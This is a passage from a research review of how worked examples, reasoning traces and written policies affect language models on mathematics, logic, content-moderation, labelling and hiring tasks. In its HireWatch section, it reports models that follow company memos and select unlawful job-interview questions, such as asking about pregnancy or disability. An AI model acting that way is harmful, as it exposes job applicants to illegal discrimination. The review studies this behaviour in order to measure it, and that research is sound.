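With the corrected scoring, few-shot prompts did about as well as zero-shot ones or worse across seven ways of choosing the eight examples, such as picking the most similar or the most complex problems. Few-shot prompts rarely led, and then only by around 0.2 points, or two or three questions on GSM8K. Examples with longer and better solutions, written by the stronger models Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, beat the ordinary examples but seldom beat the zero-shot prompt.

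Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore worked examples and use them, at most, as a guide to the output format. The evidence for the format effect is good, but "ignore" is too strong. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters made 183 errors on GSM8K without examples. Adding eight examples corrected 92 of those errors and introduced 91 new ones, for a total of 182. Random sampling cannot explain these changes, because the model always chose its most probable next word. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is √183/1,319, or about 1 percentage point, so a true gain of that size could have gone undetected.

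In another control, the researchers replaced half or all of the words in the examples with "XXX", or shuffled them, and accuracy hardly changed in most settings. But if intact examples don't improve accuracy, damaging them can't remove a gain. The control also tested only a few harmless examples. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, forty examples with false answers or steps halved the GSM8K scores of similar models, so these models can be sensitive to the content of examples when given enough of them.

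### Which models still gain

Under the corrected scoring, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and the older 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Qwen models still gained from worked examples. Since the scoring no longer penalized the zero-shot format, these gains probably come from the steps themselves. Size alone does not explain which models benefit, because the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did best without examples although it is much smaller than Llama 2. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have already learned these reasoning patterns in training, which fits Hase and Bansal's condition that an explanation must add something the model lacks.

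Those results all concern mathematics, but in logic, worked examples still helped some newer models. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used ProverQA, in which a model reads a list of facts and rules and decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. The prompts asked for reasoning and an answer, and the eight examples contained worked steps. The table shows percent accuracy on the hard questions, which need the longest chains of inference. The last column comes from a separate experiment that added irrelevant facts to the examples.

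| Model | No examples | Eight worked examples | Examples with irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 59.3 | 75.2 | 71.5 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 61.5 | 70.2 | 70.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 73.3 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |

The Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models gained 5 to 18 points from the examples. Of the four newer models, two gained and two lost slightly. On the medium questions, all eight models gained, from 1.3 points (Gemma 4 31B) to 19.7 (Gemma 4 4B). Models that do well without examples tend to gain less, but the relationship is loose. Qwen3.5 27B, for example, started at 82.0% and still gained 5.1 points. Qiu and colleagues switched off Qwen3.5's long reasoning, so the table does not show how it performs as a reasoning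 model.

Some of these gains may also come from format. The scoring program looked for the answer in a structured field that the prompt asked for. If it found none, it took the first character that looked like an answer option, such as A or B. A model without examples is more likely to miss the requested structure, so a stray "A" at the start of a sentence could count as its answer. Cheng and colleagues' correction shows how much such a rule can matter.

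### Correct examples that mislead

For the last column of the table, Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to the example questions and shuffled the order of the facts. The worked steps and answers stayed correct, and the test questions were not altered. Accuracy fell in all eight rows, by 0.2 to 6.9 points. Llama 3.1 8B scored below its zero-shot accuracy, so for this model eight of these examples were worse than none.

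Losses were much larger on a simpler task, in which models labeled film reviews as positive or negative after reading 32 solved examples without explanations. The researchers edited reviews in the examples to reverse their meaning and changed the labels to match. For instance, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (positive) became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (negative). They then tested the models on unedited reviews and averaged the results over 100 random choices of which examples to edit.

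With 32 unedited examples, Llama 2 7B scored 100.0%. With all 32 edited, it scored 56.9%, far below its zero-shot score of 96.4%. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 98.9% to 66.0%. The largest newer models hardly changed: Gemma 4 31B scored 99.9% and Qwen3.5 27B 99.4% with every example edited. Smaller models in the same families lost more, and Gemma 4 2B dropped to 83.2%. The edited reviews did more harm than examples with no sentiment. When the researchers replaced the reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east", Llama 2 7B still scored 85.6% and Llama 3.1 8B 95.1%.

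To describe this, Qiu and colleagues define the usefulness of an example *i* in a set of examples *D* by its effect on the error rate *R* over a set of test questions *Q*:

usefulness of *i* = *R*(*Q*, *D* without *i*) − *R*(*Q*, *D*)

A useful example has a positive value because removing it raises the error rate. The formula doesn't account for whether the example is correct, but it does depend on *Q*, so the same example can help with one kind of question and hurt with another.

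The film reviews are ambiguous in the same way as the refund rule. A review that contains "wonderful" and is labelled "negative" fits the instruction to judge sentiment, but it also fits a rule to give the opposite of whatever the adjective suggests. If all the examples contain such a reversal, they fit both rules equally well, and the wrong rule gives the wrong answer on an unedited review. Qiu and colleagues describe the failure in similar terms, as a shift in what the model infers from the prompt. Explaining the answer, for example with "negative, because the writer says they can't call it wonderful", would favour the correct reading. Qiu and colleagues did not try this, though it would directly test whether explanations protect a model from misleading examples.

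### Long worked solutions for reasoning models

Even near-ideal examples reduce reasoning models' accuracy. DeepSeek evaluated its R1 model without examples because it was concerned that the usual few-shot prompts might hurt performance. They might do so because researchers wrote the examples for weaker models, whose reasoning was cruder than R1's. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation by using examples with reasoning written by R1.

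They gave five models long worked solutions from a collection of 114,000. Three of the models were Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The other two, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, were distilled from R1, meaning that DeepSeek had trained them on R1's outputs. For each test question, a search program found the most similar solved problems. The tests were AIME 2025, a 30-problem mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

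All five models did worse on both tests when the prompt included examples. One example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16% on AIME and 1 to 5% on GPQA, and three lowered it by up to 35% on AIME and 4 to 8% on GPQA. If these are percentage points, the smallest AIME loss is about two problems out of 30. But the loss appears in every model and grows with more examples, so it is unlikely to be chance.

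Lack of space may explain part of the effect. The worked solutions for AIME averaged about 6,100 tokens of reasoning and 750 of final answer, so three of them take up about 21,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues give a default limit of 32,000 tokens for prompt and output together. If that limit applied here, a model with three examples had about 11,000 tokens left for its own reasoning, while a model without examples had nearly three times as many. A control with three irrelevant texts of the same length would have separated the effect of the examples' length from the effect of their content.

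Wang and colleagues instead look for the cause in the content. They write the model's output as two stages, in which it first produces reasoning *z* for a question *x* and then an answer *y*. The examples *D* can affect both:

p(*y*, *z* | *x*, *D*) = p(*z* | *x*, *D*) · p(*y* | *x*, *z*, *D*)

They propose that the examples do harm in two ways. A model may treat the new question as the same problem as the example and copy its steps or conclusions, or it may fail to extract the useful method from the example and apply it.

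Wang and colleagues' main case of copying is not convincing. The example problem is about arranging the digits 1 to 8 into two numbers, and its solution splits the digits into two groups with sums of around 18. The test question asks which eight-digit numbers made from the same digits are divisible by 22, and the model concludes that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions both add up to 18. This is true, although Wang and colleagues call it a misapplied shortcut. For a multiple of 11, the two sums must differ by a multiple of 11, and the difference must be even because the digits add up to 36. A difference of 22 would leave four digits with a sum of 7, but the smallest possible sum is 10, so the two sums must be equal. The model did overlook that the last digit has to be even.

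A question about choosing chairs in a row is a better case. No chosen chair may have chosen neighbours on both sides, which rules out three in a row. The worked example listed forbidden pairs. The model should have used the same method to list the patterns forbidden in the new question, but it reused the pairs and ruled out any two adjacent chairs. Wang and colleagues class this as a failure to transfer the method, though it could equally count as copying. The paper supports both mechanisms with selected cases and does not report how often each occurs.

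### Turning examples into insights

The two-stage formula suggests a simple repair. Wang and colleagues let the model write its reasoning with one example in the prompt, then removed the example before the model answered. This did better than leaving the example in place but worse than using no example, so the damage was already present in the reasoning. Their full remedy, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), keeps the example's solution away from the reasoning as well:

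1. The model compares the example question with the new question and notes similarities and differences, without solving anything.
2. It reads the example's worked solution and writes down only the methods that might carry over.
3. It solves the new question using those notes, without seeing the solution.

An extended version, I2S+, then has the model criticize and revise its reasoning for up to three rounds. The researchers compared both versions with majority voting, which uses no examples and takes the most common of 3 or 32 answers from the model. Counting only calls that include the question, 3 votes use as many as I2S, and 32 votes use roughly as many as I2S+. The table shows percent accuracy.

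| Model | Test | No examples | I2S | 3 votes | I2S+ | 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 7B | AIME | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| R1-distilled 14B | AIME | 50.0 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | AIME | 36.0 | 41.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| R1-distilled 7B | GPQA | 51.3 | 53.3 | 53.1 | 55.2 | 55.7 |
| R1-distilled 14B | GPQA | 59.5 | 59.6 | 59.5 | 63.0 | 60.3 |
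| Qwen3 1.7B | GPQA | 39.0 | 40.3 | 40.1 | 42.4 | 41.9 |

I2S beat the prompt without examples in all six rows, by 4 to 6 points on AIME and by 0.1 to 2 on GPQA. Voting without any examples achieved most of this gain. I2S led three votes by 1.3 to 2.7 points on AIME and by at most 0.2 on GPQA, and thirty-two votes beat I2S+ in all three AIME rows and one GPQA row. A good part of the gain therefore comes from more computation, and the insights alone could have contributed little.

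The I2S+ scores are also somewhat too high, because each is the best result from one, two or three rounds of revision. On AIME, Qwen3 1.7B scored 42.7% after one round, 40.7% after two and 42.0% after three, and the table lists the 42.7%. In practice, a user would have to choose the number of rounds before seeing the scores.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rose from 34.0% to 48.0% on AIME with I2S, the largest gain in the study, while o1-mini gained only 2.7 points. Of the two, only o1-mini is a reasoning model, so the results fit the idea that models gain less from supplied methods when they already reason at length, though two models are too few to establish it.

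The method resembles FLEx, which replaced individual corrections with a summary of general rules. In both cases, text about a method worked better than the raw material a model had extracted it from. However, Wang and colleagues did not test their procedure with an unrelated example, so they cannot tell whether the insights helped or whether it helped to have the model think about the question three times.

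### When the model's own reasoning lowers accuracy

A model's own reasoning can also hurt its performance. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on tasks whose examples follow a hidden rule. In one task, [81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89] becomes [41, 0, 89] and [20, 89, 0, 53, 73] becomes [53, 73], and the model has to give the output for a new list. The rule is to keep everything after the first zero. The examples contain no explanations, so the only reasoning is what the model writes itself.

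Sixteen models answered 8,594 questions from nine datasets, once directly and once after writing out their reasoning. Direct answers scored 5.1 points higher on average, roughly 30% against 25%. The gap was larger on grid and symbol puzzles than on language tasks, and it grew with the number of examples in the two datasets where the researchers varied that number. More elaborate reasoning formats scored even lower.

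Zheng and colleagues suspected that reasoning harmed the models by pushing the examples further from the answer. To test this, they replaced the model's reasoning with unrelated filler, the equivalent of a control explanation. Before answering, the model had to recite one, two, four or eight Shakespeare sonnets, or count down from 50, 100, 200 or 400. Accuracy generally fell as the filler grew longer, so distance matters. But on two of the datasets, the filler did less harm than real reasoning, even when it was longer. Wrong ideas about the rule apparently hurt accuracy more than unrelated text does.

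A second experiment kept the reasoning but removed the distance it put between the examples and the answer. The researchers collected the reasoning each model had written, used GPT-4o mini to delete the final answer, and placed the rest before the examples. The model then answered directly. Scores were much higher than when the model reasoned after the examples, but lower than when it answered directly without any reasoning. The reasoning was now in effect an explanation in the prompt, and it still lowered accuracy because it was often wrong.

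Zheng and colleagues found that the models were weak at stating the rule themselves but more accurate at producing the output when given the true rule. On one dataset of invented words, a model both stated the right rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3% of cases, but it answered 16.7% correctly after reasoning. Many correct answers therefore followed a wrong account of the rule. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, explained one list problem with a rule about numbers larger than their neighbours. That rule would have produced [89, 21, 53, 40], but the model gave the right answer, [53, 40, 93]. A model's stated reasoning may therefore not be the cause of its answer. The results also suggest that a correct rule in the prompt could help where the model's own guess does harm.

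Reasoning models cannot easily answer without reasoning, so Zheng and colleagues compared them with other models that answered directly, on three datasets:

| Model | How it answers | MiniARC | COGS | RAVEN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | directly | 23.5 | 20.4 | 23.7 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | directly | 24.8 | 36.0 | 24.3 | 28.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | directly | 26.7 | 24.4 | 25.3 | 25.5 |
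| DeepSeek-V3 | directly | 27.5 | 30.8 | 21.1 | 26.5 |
| QwQ 32B | after long reasoning | 18.7 | 13.0 | 8.8 | 13.5 |
| o1-mini | after long reasoning | 30.2 | 10.6 | 15.3 | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | after long reasoning | 28.9 | 24.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that direct answers match or beat long reasoning with far less computation. The reasoning models wrote about 40 times as much text, so the difference in computation is clear, but the difference in accuracy is less so. Reasoning models got the best scores on both MiniARC and RAVEN, and R1 has a higher average than three of the four models that answered directly. R1 and V3 are the fairest comparison because DeepSeek built them on the same base model, and their averages are within half a point of each other.

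The absolute scores are also out of date. No model in the study solved more than 18% of the ARC grid puzzles, with or without reasoning, but later reasoning models, beginning with a preview version of OpenAI's o3, have scored far higher on similar puzzles. Stating the rule before answering can do much less harm when a model usually finds the right rule.

### Reasoning borrowed from another model

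Giving a model reasoning about the very question it has to answer is a much stronger intervention than giving it worked examples. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, took one model's written reasoning and put it where another model would have written its own. They used five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and had o4-mini delete any sentence that stated the answer.

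One test was MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a clinical value. On 100 of its questions, two models gave the same answer 25% of the time, which rose to 66% when they received the same reasoning. Pal and colleagues call this generalization because an explanation from one model leads others to the same conclusion. In the rest of this literature, generalization means answering new cases correctly, and models can agree on a wrong answer.

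The table compares accuracy, in percent, by the source of the reasoning (rows) and the model that read it (columns).

| Source of the reasoning | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker 7B | GPT-OSS 20B | QwQ 32B | DAPO 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 | 29 |
| The model itself | 14 | 24 | 43 | 38 | 41 | 32 |
| Nemotron 1.5B | 14 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 | 23 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 26 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 44 | 39 |
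| QwQ 32B | 34 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 37 | 37 |

Good reasoning helped weak models. OpenThinker rose from 24% with its own reasoning to 44% with that of GPT-OSS, about the score of GPT-OSS itself. Strong models did worse when given bad reasoning. GPT-OSS fell from 45% with no reasoning to 24% with Nemotron's, a drop of more than three standard errors. The models followed the supplied steps closely whether they were good or bad, whereas Cheng and colleagues describe strong models as largely ignoring worked examples.

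Average accuracy was at most 40% for every source of reasoning, including mixtures that the researchers assembled sentence by sentence from several models. If two models agree on 66% of questions and are both right on at most 40%, they must share a wrong answer on at least 26%. Some of the agreement is also expected because a medical calculation without its last line still contains the formula and the patient's numbers, so any model that can finish the arithmetic will get the same value.

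Further training can raise agreement without raising accuracy. Pal and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and trained it on MedCalc-Bench with rewards for correct answers. Its own accuracy rose from 11% to 18%. When other models read its reasoning, their agreement with each other rose from 11% to 39%, but their average accuracy went from 30% to 29%. The same training on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the readers' agreement from 25% to 46% and their accuracy from 25% to 44%.

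Human readers may not notice the difference. Fifteen researchers in computer science or health care rated the clarity of reasoning from four sources, and their ratings correlated more closely with agreement between models than with accuracy. With only four sources, this is weak evidence, and the participants judged how understandable the reasoning was without having to use it.

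## Reasons and details added to written policies

Companies usually give the models they deploy a written policy. In the four experiments below, researchers kept the task fixed and added or removed parts of a policy, a labelling guideline or a legal instruction. Three of the experiments changed only rules and details, and the fourth, presented as testing the effect of reasons, does so imperfectly.

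### Four versions of Bluesky's policy

Majumdar and colleagues built their benchmark, ModerationBench, from 4,000 posts on the social media platform Bluesky, many of them with images. It has four sets of 1,000 posts: a random sample, posts that Bluesky's moderation system had labelled as harmful, unlabelled posts that closely resemble the labelled ones, and posts by verified organizations such as news outlets and universities. Two of the researchers judged each post by hand, and a third settled disagreements. The share judged unsafe was 2.7% for the random posts, 83.7% for the labelled posts, 34.6% for the similar unlabelled posts and zero for the organizations' posts.

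Twelve models then chose one of 11 labels for each post. Nine of the labels are kinds of harm, such as "threat", "rude" and "nudity", and the other two are "other unsafe" and "no moderation". Every prompt defined the labels, and some also included the rationale, the details or both.

| Part | Rules | Words | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 11 | 242 | a one-sentence definition of each label |
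| Rationale | 88 | 1,574 | Bluesky's Community Guidelines |
| Details | 78 | 1,198 | scope notes and exceptions for individual labels |

Apart from a general aim and the four principles, the rationale is mostly prohibitions and exceptions, although it is meant to explain the reasons for the policy. For example, users may not impersonate others, sell weapons or infringe copyright, but they may post about hunting and fishing. The prompt with labels and rationale therefore mainly tests a second, broader set of rules.

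The added text is closer to pure operational detail. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers took scope notes from Hive, the company whose image classifier Bluesky uses, and had Claude Sonnet turn them into policy points. For labels that people apply, such as "rude", they added phrases from Bluesky's transparency report. One phrase exempts crude language about a situation or object rather than a person.

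The main score is F1. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are unsafe, recall is the share of unsafe posts that the model flags, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that flags everything has perfect recall but very low precision, so its F1 is low too. On the random posts, with the full policy in the prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67, for an F1 of 0.60. Bluesky's own system raised no false alarms but missed most of the unsafe posts, so its F1 was 0.22.

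The rationale raised F1 on the random posts compared with labels alone, most clearly for the Qwen models. The details raised it for every model, by up to 25%. The paper plots the scores for the four prompts without printing the values, so most of these gains have no exact figures.

Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. With labels alone, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. The details roughly halved the flagging rate. The rationale reduced flagging for most models, but not for Gemma 3 and Mistral. Adding the rationale to the details slightly raised flagging for some models. This may be because the guidelines prohibit many things that have no label, such as spam and copyright infringement, which gives a model more grounds for choosing "other unsafe".

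The details helped more than the rationale even though they are about 400 words shorter, so length alone cannot explain the difference. According to one sentence in the appendix, the labels-and-details prompt contained the guidelines instead of the detailed rules, which would swap the two results. That sentence is probably a mistake, because the prompt template and the rest of the paper contradict it.

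### How few posts decide the score

The random sample contains even fewer unsafe posts than the 27 implied by the 2.7% figure. The published recalls of 0.58 and 0.12 match 14 and 3 posts out of 24 but no whole number out of 27, and the appendix gives the unsafe share as 2.4%. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 16 of the 24, a recall of 67% with a 95% confidence interval of about 19 points either way.

False alarms also affect F1 considerably. With the full policy, Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, caught 16 unsafe posts and wrongly flagged 22 safe ones, for an F1 of 0.52. Ten more false alarms would have lowered it to 0.44.

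The added text produced changes of about that size. Across the four prompts, 95% of Gemma 4's decisions on whether to flag a random post stayed the same, as did 96% of Qwen3.5's. With the rationale added, the models cleared 1 to 2% of posts that they had flagged with labels alone. They also flagged about 1% of posts that they had previously left alone, but cleared these once the prompt included the details. The net effect of the rationale on these two models therefore comes from perhaps ten posts.

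The lookalike posts are a better sample, since the annotators found about 350 of them unsafe. The details raised F1 on these posts too, but by less than on the random posts. On the posts that Bluesky had already labelled, F1 was high and hardly changed from prompt to prompt.

The reference answers also favour the details. The annotators judged posts by Bluesky's label definitions and wrote a codebook with rules for edge cases, including artistic nudity, figurative violent language and political criticism. The details in the prompts contain similar exceptions for hyperbole and political debate. A model that follows them is therefore likely to agree with the annotators, who did not use the guidelines. If a principle led a model to a better judgement than the codebook's, the benchmark would score it as an error.

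### Which rules the models cited

Majumdar and colleagues also asked each model to briefly justify its decision on each post that Bluesky had labelled and to quote the policy sentences that supported it. Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the 177 rules in the full policy. For the other three models they examined, the share was between 46.9% and 47.5%. Citations of the rationale clustered on a few rules about safety and respect for others.

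This does not show that half of the policy is useless. The researchers chose these posts to cover nine kinds of harm, so rules about copyright or ban evasion had nothing to apply to. The models also cited rules after deciding, and Zheng and colleagues' list puzzles showed that a model's account of a rule can differ from whatever produced its answer.

The citations are more informative where two models disagree. One post reads "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma 4 labelled it a threat and cited the ban on glorifying violence against groups. Qwen3.5 considered it safe and cited two exceptions for harsh political criticism. The prompt gives those exceptions for the intolerance and rudeness labels, but Qwen3.5 applied them to a possible threat.

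The policy supports both models' decisions because it does not say which of the two provisions takes priority. More operational detail, such as whether the exceptions apply to threats, could settle how to label this post. A sentence explaining what the threat label is meant to prevent might also settle it, along with cases that nobody listed, but the experiment did not include one. People found such cases hard too. Two of the researchers independently chose the better decision in each disagreement between these models, and their agreement was only 0.27 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

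### Rules against past decisions

A prompt can also show a model how moderators decided earlier cases. Majumdar and colleagues compare this approach to common law, which relies on past rulings, and written rules to civil law, which relies on a code. Their second set of prompts contained the label definitions, ten flagged posts for each kind of harm and ten safe posts. The flagged posts came from Bluesky's moderation decisions and the safe ones from the verified organizations.

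The best method of choosing past decisions picked the posts closest to the average for their label, and the worst picked the flagged posts most similar to the one under review. Across ten models, the false-alarm rate on random posts was 13.6% with the best method, 28.7% with the worst and 17.2% when the past decisions were chosen at random. A harmless post with a swear word will resemble some post that Bluesky flagged as rude, and the models seem to have flagged it because of that resemblance. An earlier study by He and colleagues found a similar weakness in examples chosen by similarity for language inference.

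The table compares the full policy with the typical past decisions on the random posts. The counts follow from the paper's precision, recall and F1 scores if 24 posts were unsafe; the paper does not report them directly.

| Model | Guidance | Unsafe posts caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Full policy | 16 | 22 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Past decisions | 22 | 48 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Full policy | 16 | 13 | 0.60 |
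| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Past decisions | 16 | 14 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Full policy | 14 | 31 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Past decisions | 21 | 56 | 0.42 |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of guidance reach comparable peak effectiveness, which is true of F1. But only Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved the same way under both. With past decisions, GPT-5.6 Terra caught 50% more unsafe posts and raised 25 more false alarms. That might suit a platform whose staff review every flagged post better than one that hides flagged posts automatically.

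Gemma 4's higher recall may come partly from the procedure. Ten examples for every label did not fit into one prompt for the open models, so the researchers split the labels into three groups and asked about each group separately. If the model named a harm in any of its three answers, the post counted as unsafe. A model that gets three chances to flag a post will flag more posts even if it learns nothing from the examples.

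The examples may also have encouraged flagging. The annotators disagreed with about one in six of Bluesky's labels in their sample, so some of the past decisions were probably wrong. The safe examples came from institutions, whose posts tend to be more formal than ordinary ones. A model could have learned from the contrast that informal or crude language is a warning sign. Of 27 posts that Gemma 4 considered safe with the rules but unsafe with the past decisions, the annotators considered 22 safe.

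Prompts with past decisions were also slower and more expensive. Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy and about 10 with typical past decisions, because the prompts with past decisions contained many images. Running the whole benchmark on GPT-5.6 Terra cost $63 with the full policy and $2,001 with past decisions. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the cost rose from $41 to $113. The researchers did not test a prompt that combines the details with a few past decisions.

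A written policy has less effect on a model trained to apply a different one. Llama Guard 4 is a version of Llama 4 that Meta trained to detect unsafe content according to its own list of harms. With that list, it scored an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts. Bluesky's labels and details raised its score to 0.24, below the 0.44 that the ordinary Llama 4 reached with Bluesky's policy. This fits the earlier calculation with a prior of 0.95, where a good reason was too weak to overturn the model's starting assumption.

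### "Rationales" that are operational details

Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, removed what they call rationales from a set of labelling instructions. They work at Duolingo and wanted to match practice sentences to the fictional characters in its language-learning app. A model reads a sentence in one of 11 languages and decides, for each of nine attributes, such as being male, a parent or a meat-eater, whether the sentence implies that the speaker has it.

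The full prompt for each attribute contains what Gao and colleagues describe as expanded operational rules and corner cases. The reduced prompt keeps a general definition and, usually, one solved example. Both ask the model to write an explanation before its score, so the experiment changes the instructions but not whether the model reasons.

The general definition of a meat-eater is someone who eats meat, poultry, seafood or eggs. Under the full instructions, "I seldom go fishing" counts as evidence that the speaker is a meat-eater, but "I never go fishing" does not. "Cats eat fish" also counts, although it is not about the speaker's diet. The gender rules say a model should not infer the speaker's gender from their partner, so "My wife is smart" implies that the speaker is an adult but not that they are a man. These instructions give operational details but no reasons.

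The table shows how many points of F1 each model gained from having them in the prompt.

| Attribute | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | +19.0 | +30.1 | +11.8 | +6.2 |
| Female | +16.6 | +21.5 | +17.8 | +6.1 |
| Child | +12.3 | −0.7 | +3.8 | −1.1 |
| Adult | +5.0 | −1.7 | +13.9 | +24.1 |
| Elderly | +20.2 | +27.0 | +18.6 | +6.2 |
| Parent | −5.4 | +10.6 | +17.5 | +2.7 |
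| Meat-eater | +19.1 | +59.0 | +34.0 | +11.9 |
| Vegetarian | −11.4 | +14.2 | +4.1 | +6.1 |
| Serious | −1.9 | −4.3 | −1.5 | not comparable |

The details raised scores in 27 of the 35 comparisons, and the average gain across all 35 was 11.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash depended on them most. Removing them lowered its score on six of the nine attributes, and on five of those it lost more than any other model. Its F1 for meat-eaters fell from 83.0 to 24.0.

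The gains are largest where Duolingo's convention is hard to guess, such as the rule that fishing implies eating meat. The label "serious", for sentences about themes such as death, illness or crime, is closer to ordinary usage, and three models did slightly better on it without the details. Gao and colleagues suggest the details sometimes added ambiguity or constrained the models too much. The losses are small enough to be chance, though they are all in the same direction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result for "serious" is unusable because the model explained its answer by referring to the solved example instead of the new sentence in 76% of cases with the reduced prompt.

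These gains are weak evidence of how models handle unforeseen cases. The annotators who produced the reference answers worked from the same guidelines that the researchers turned into prompts, so including the rules in a prompt gives the model the definition of a correct answer. The annotators also reported difficult sentences as they worked, and the team expanded the guidelines to cover the recurring ones. This is a sensible way to run a labelling project, but it means the team wrote the details with sentences like the test items in view, so nearly every test item was a foreseen case.

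The size of the gains still matters to policy writers. On average, adding details helped more than most answer explanations did in the few-shot studies, probably because the details contained information the models did not have. Hase and Bansal's condition for a useful explanation also applies to written policies, such as a rule about fishing.

### A legal reminder and the text of the law

Public law is a useful contrast because a model has probably read about it in training. Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026), in *HireWatch*, had 18 models prepare job interviews by selecting 25 questions from a bank of 200. Fifty of the 200 are unlawful to ask under US federal employment law, such as "Are you pregnant?", so a model choosing at random would pick 25% unlawful questions on average. Nine lawyers checked the researchers' classification of the questions.

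The researchers varied the pressure on the model and the legal instruction separately. With nothing but a description of the job, no model's selection was more than 6.6% unlawful on average. Some prompts added a memo that pushed the model towards unlawful topics, from a hiring manager, a senior executive, the company's written policy or its insurer. A prompt could also contain one of three legal instructions:

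- one sentence telling the model to comply with US federal employment law;
- the same sentence, followed by the names of five laws and an instruction not to ask about protected characteristics such as race or religion;
- all of that plus about 1,700 tokens of text from statutes and regulations.

The table shows by how many percentage points each instruction reduced the share of unlawful questions, for the median model.

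| Memo from | One sentence | Laws named | Laws named and quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | 0.88 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| Senior executive | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Company policy | 5.72 | 10.59 | 10.91 |
| Insurer | 5.61 | 7.53 | 6.86 |

Naming the laws and topics helped more than the single sentence, but quoting the legal text added almost nothing. Nghiem and colleagues suggest that the models may already know the law and mainly need an instruction to follow it. Human resources professionals responded to the instruction in much the same way. With the company policy memo, 11.6% of their questions were unlawful, compared with 1.9% when the prompt also named the laws.

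The legal text also had little room to improve the results. Averaged over the four memos, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of unlawful questions fell from 36.9% to 1.2% once the prompt named the laws, so quoting them could have removed at most another 1.2 points. The comparison shows that the extra text is unnecessary for such models on this task, but the averages don't show whether it would help where a short reminder fails.

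The quoted text also doesn't explain the law's purpose. One of the unlawful questions that models chose most often was "Do you need reasonable accommodation to perform this job?" It sounds considerate, and someone who knows only that employers may not ask about disabilities could easily miss the problem. Guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, explains that the question is likely to reveal whether an applicant has a disability. The models apparently did not see this explanation, since the paper describes the quoted material as statutes and regulations. Adding that one sentence would have tested the effect of a stated reason better than adding 1,700 tokens of legal text.

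Some of the memos give reasons for asking the unlawful questions. In one version of the executive's memo, the executive explains that a bad hire cost the company $200,000, so the interviewer must find out about the candidate's health and personal commitments. The company policy gives no reason and only lists areas that the interview must cover, such as health and family obligations. The policy and the insurer's memo increased unlawful questions most, and the executive's memo increased them least. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose no unlawful questions when it saw only the job duties and 63.4% when the prompt included the policy.

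This might suggest that models respond more to a formal requirement than to a reason, but the memos differ in other ways. The executive mentions the company's hiring guidelines before asking the interviewer to go further, which may remind a model of the law. The policy lists specific topics that closely match the unlawful questions. A fair test would compare the policy memo with and without a sentence explaining why the company wants the information.

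### Knowing a rule and carrying it out

All of these tasks end with a label or a list, so a model that understands the policy has little else to do. An agent, a model that acts through software or a robot, also has to carry out the policy. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures understanding and execution separately. Each of its 160 tasks has a goal and an arbitrary rule about how to achieve it, such as which letter case to use when rewriting a notification. The rule comes in three versions that require different behaviour in the same situation, and the agent learns it from a written description or a video demonstration.

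Without any rule, the three agents tested on a subset of 54 tasks succeeded at most 8.1% of the time on a computer and never with a simulated robot. To test understanding, Liu and colleagues showed the agent a video of the rule and then asked a multiple-choice question about it before its first action. They asked the question in a separate copy of the conversation so that answering it could not affect the agent's performance.

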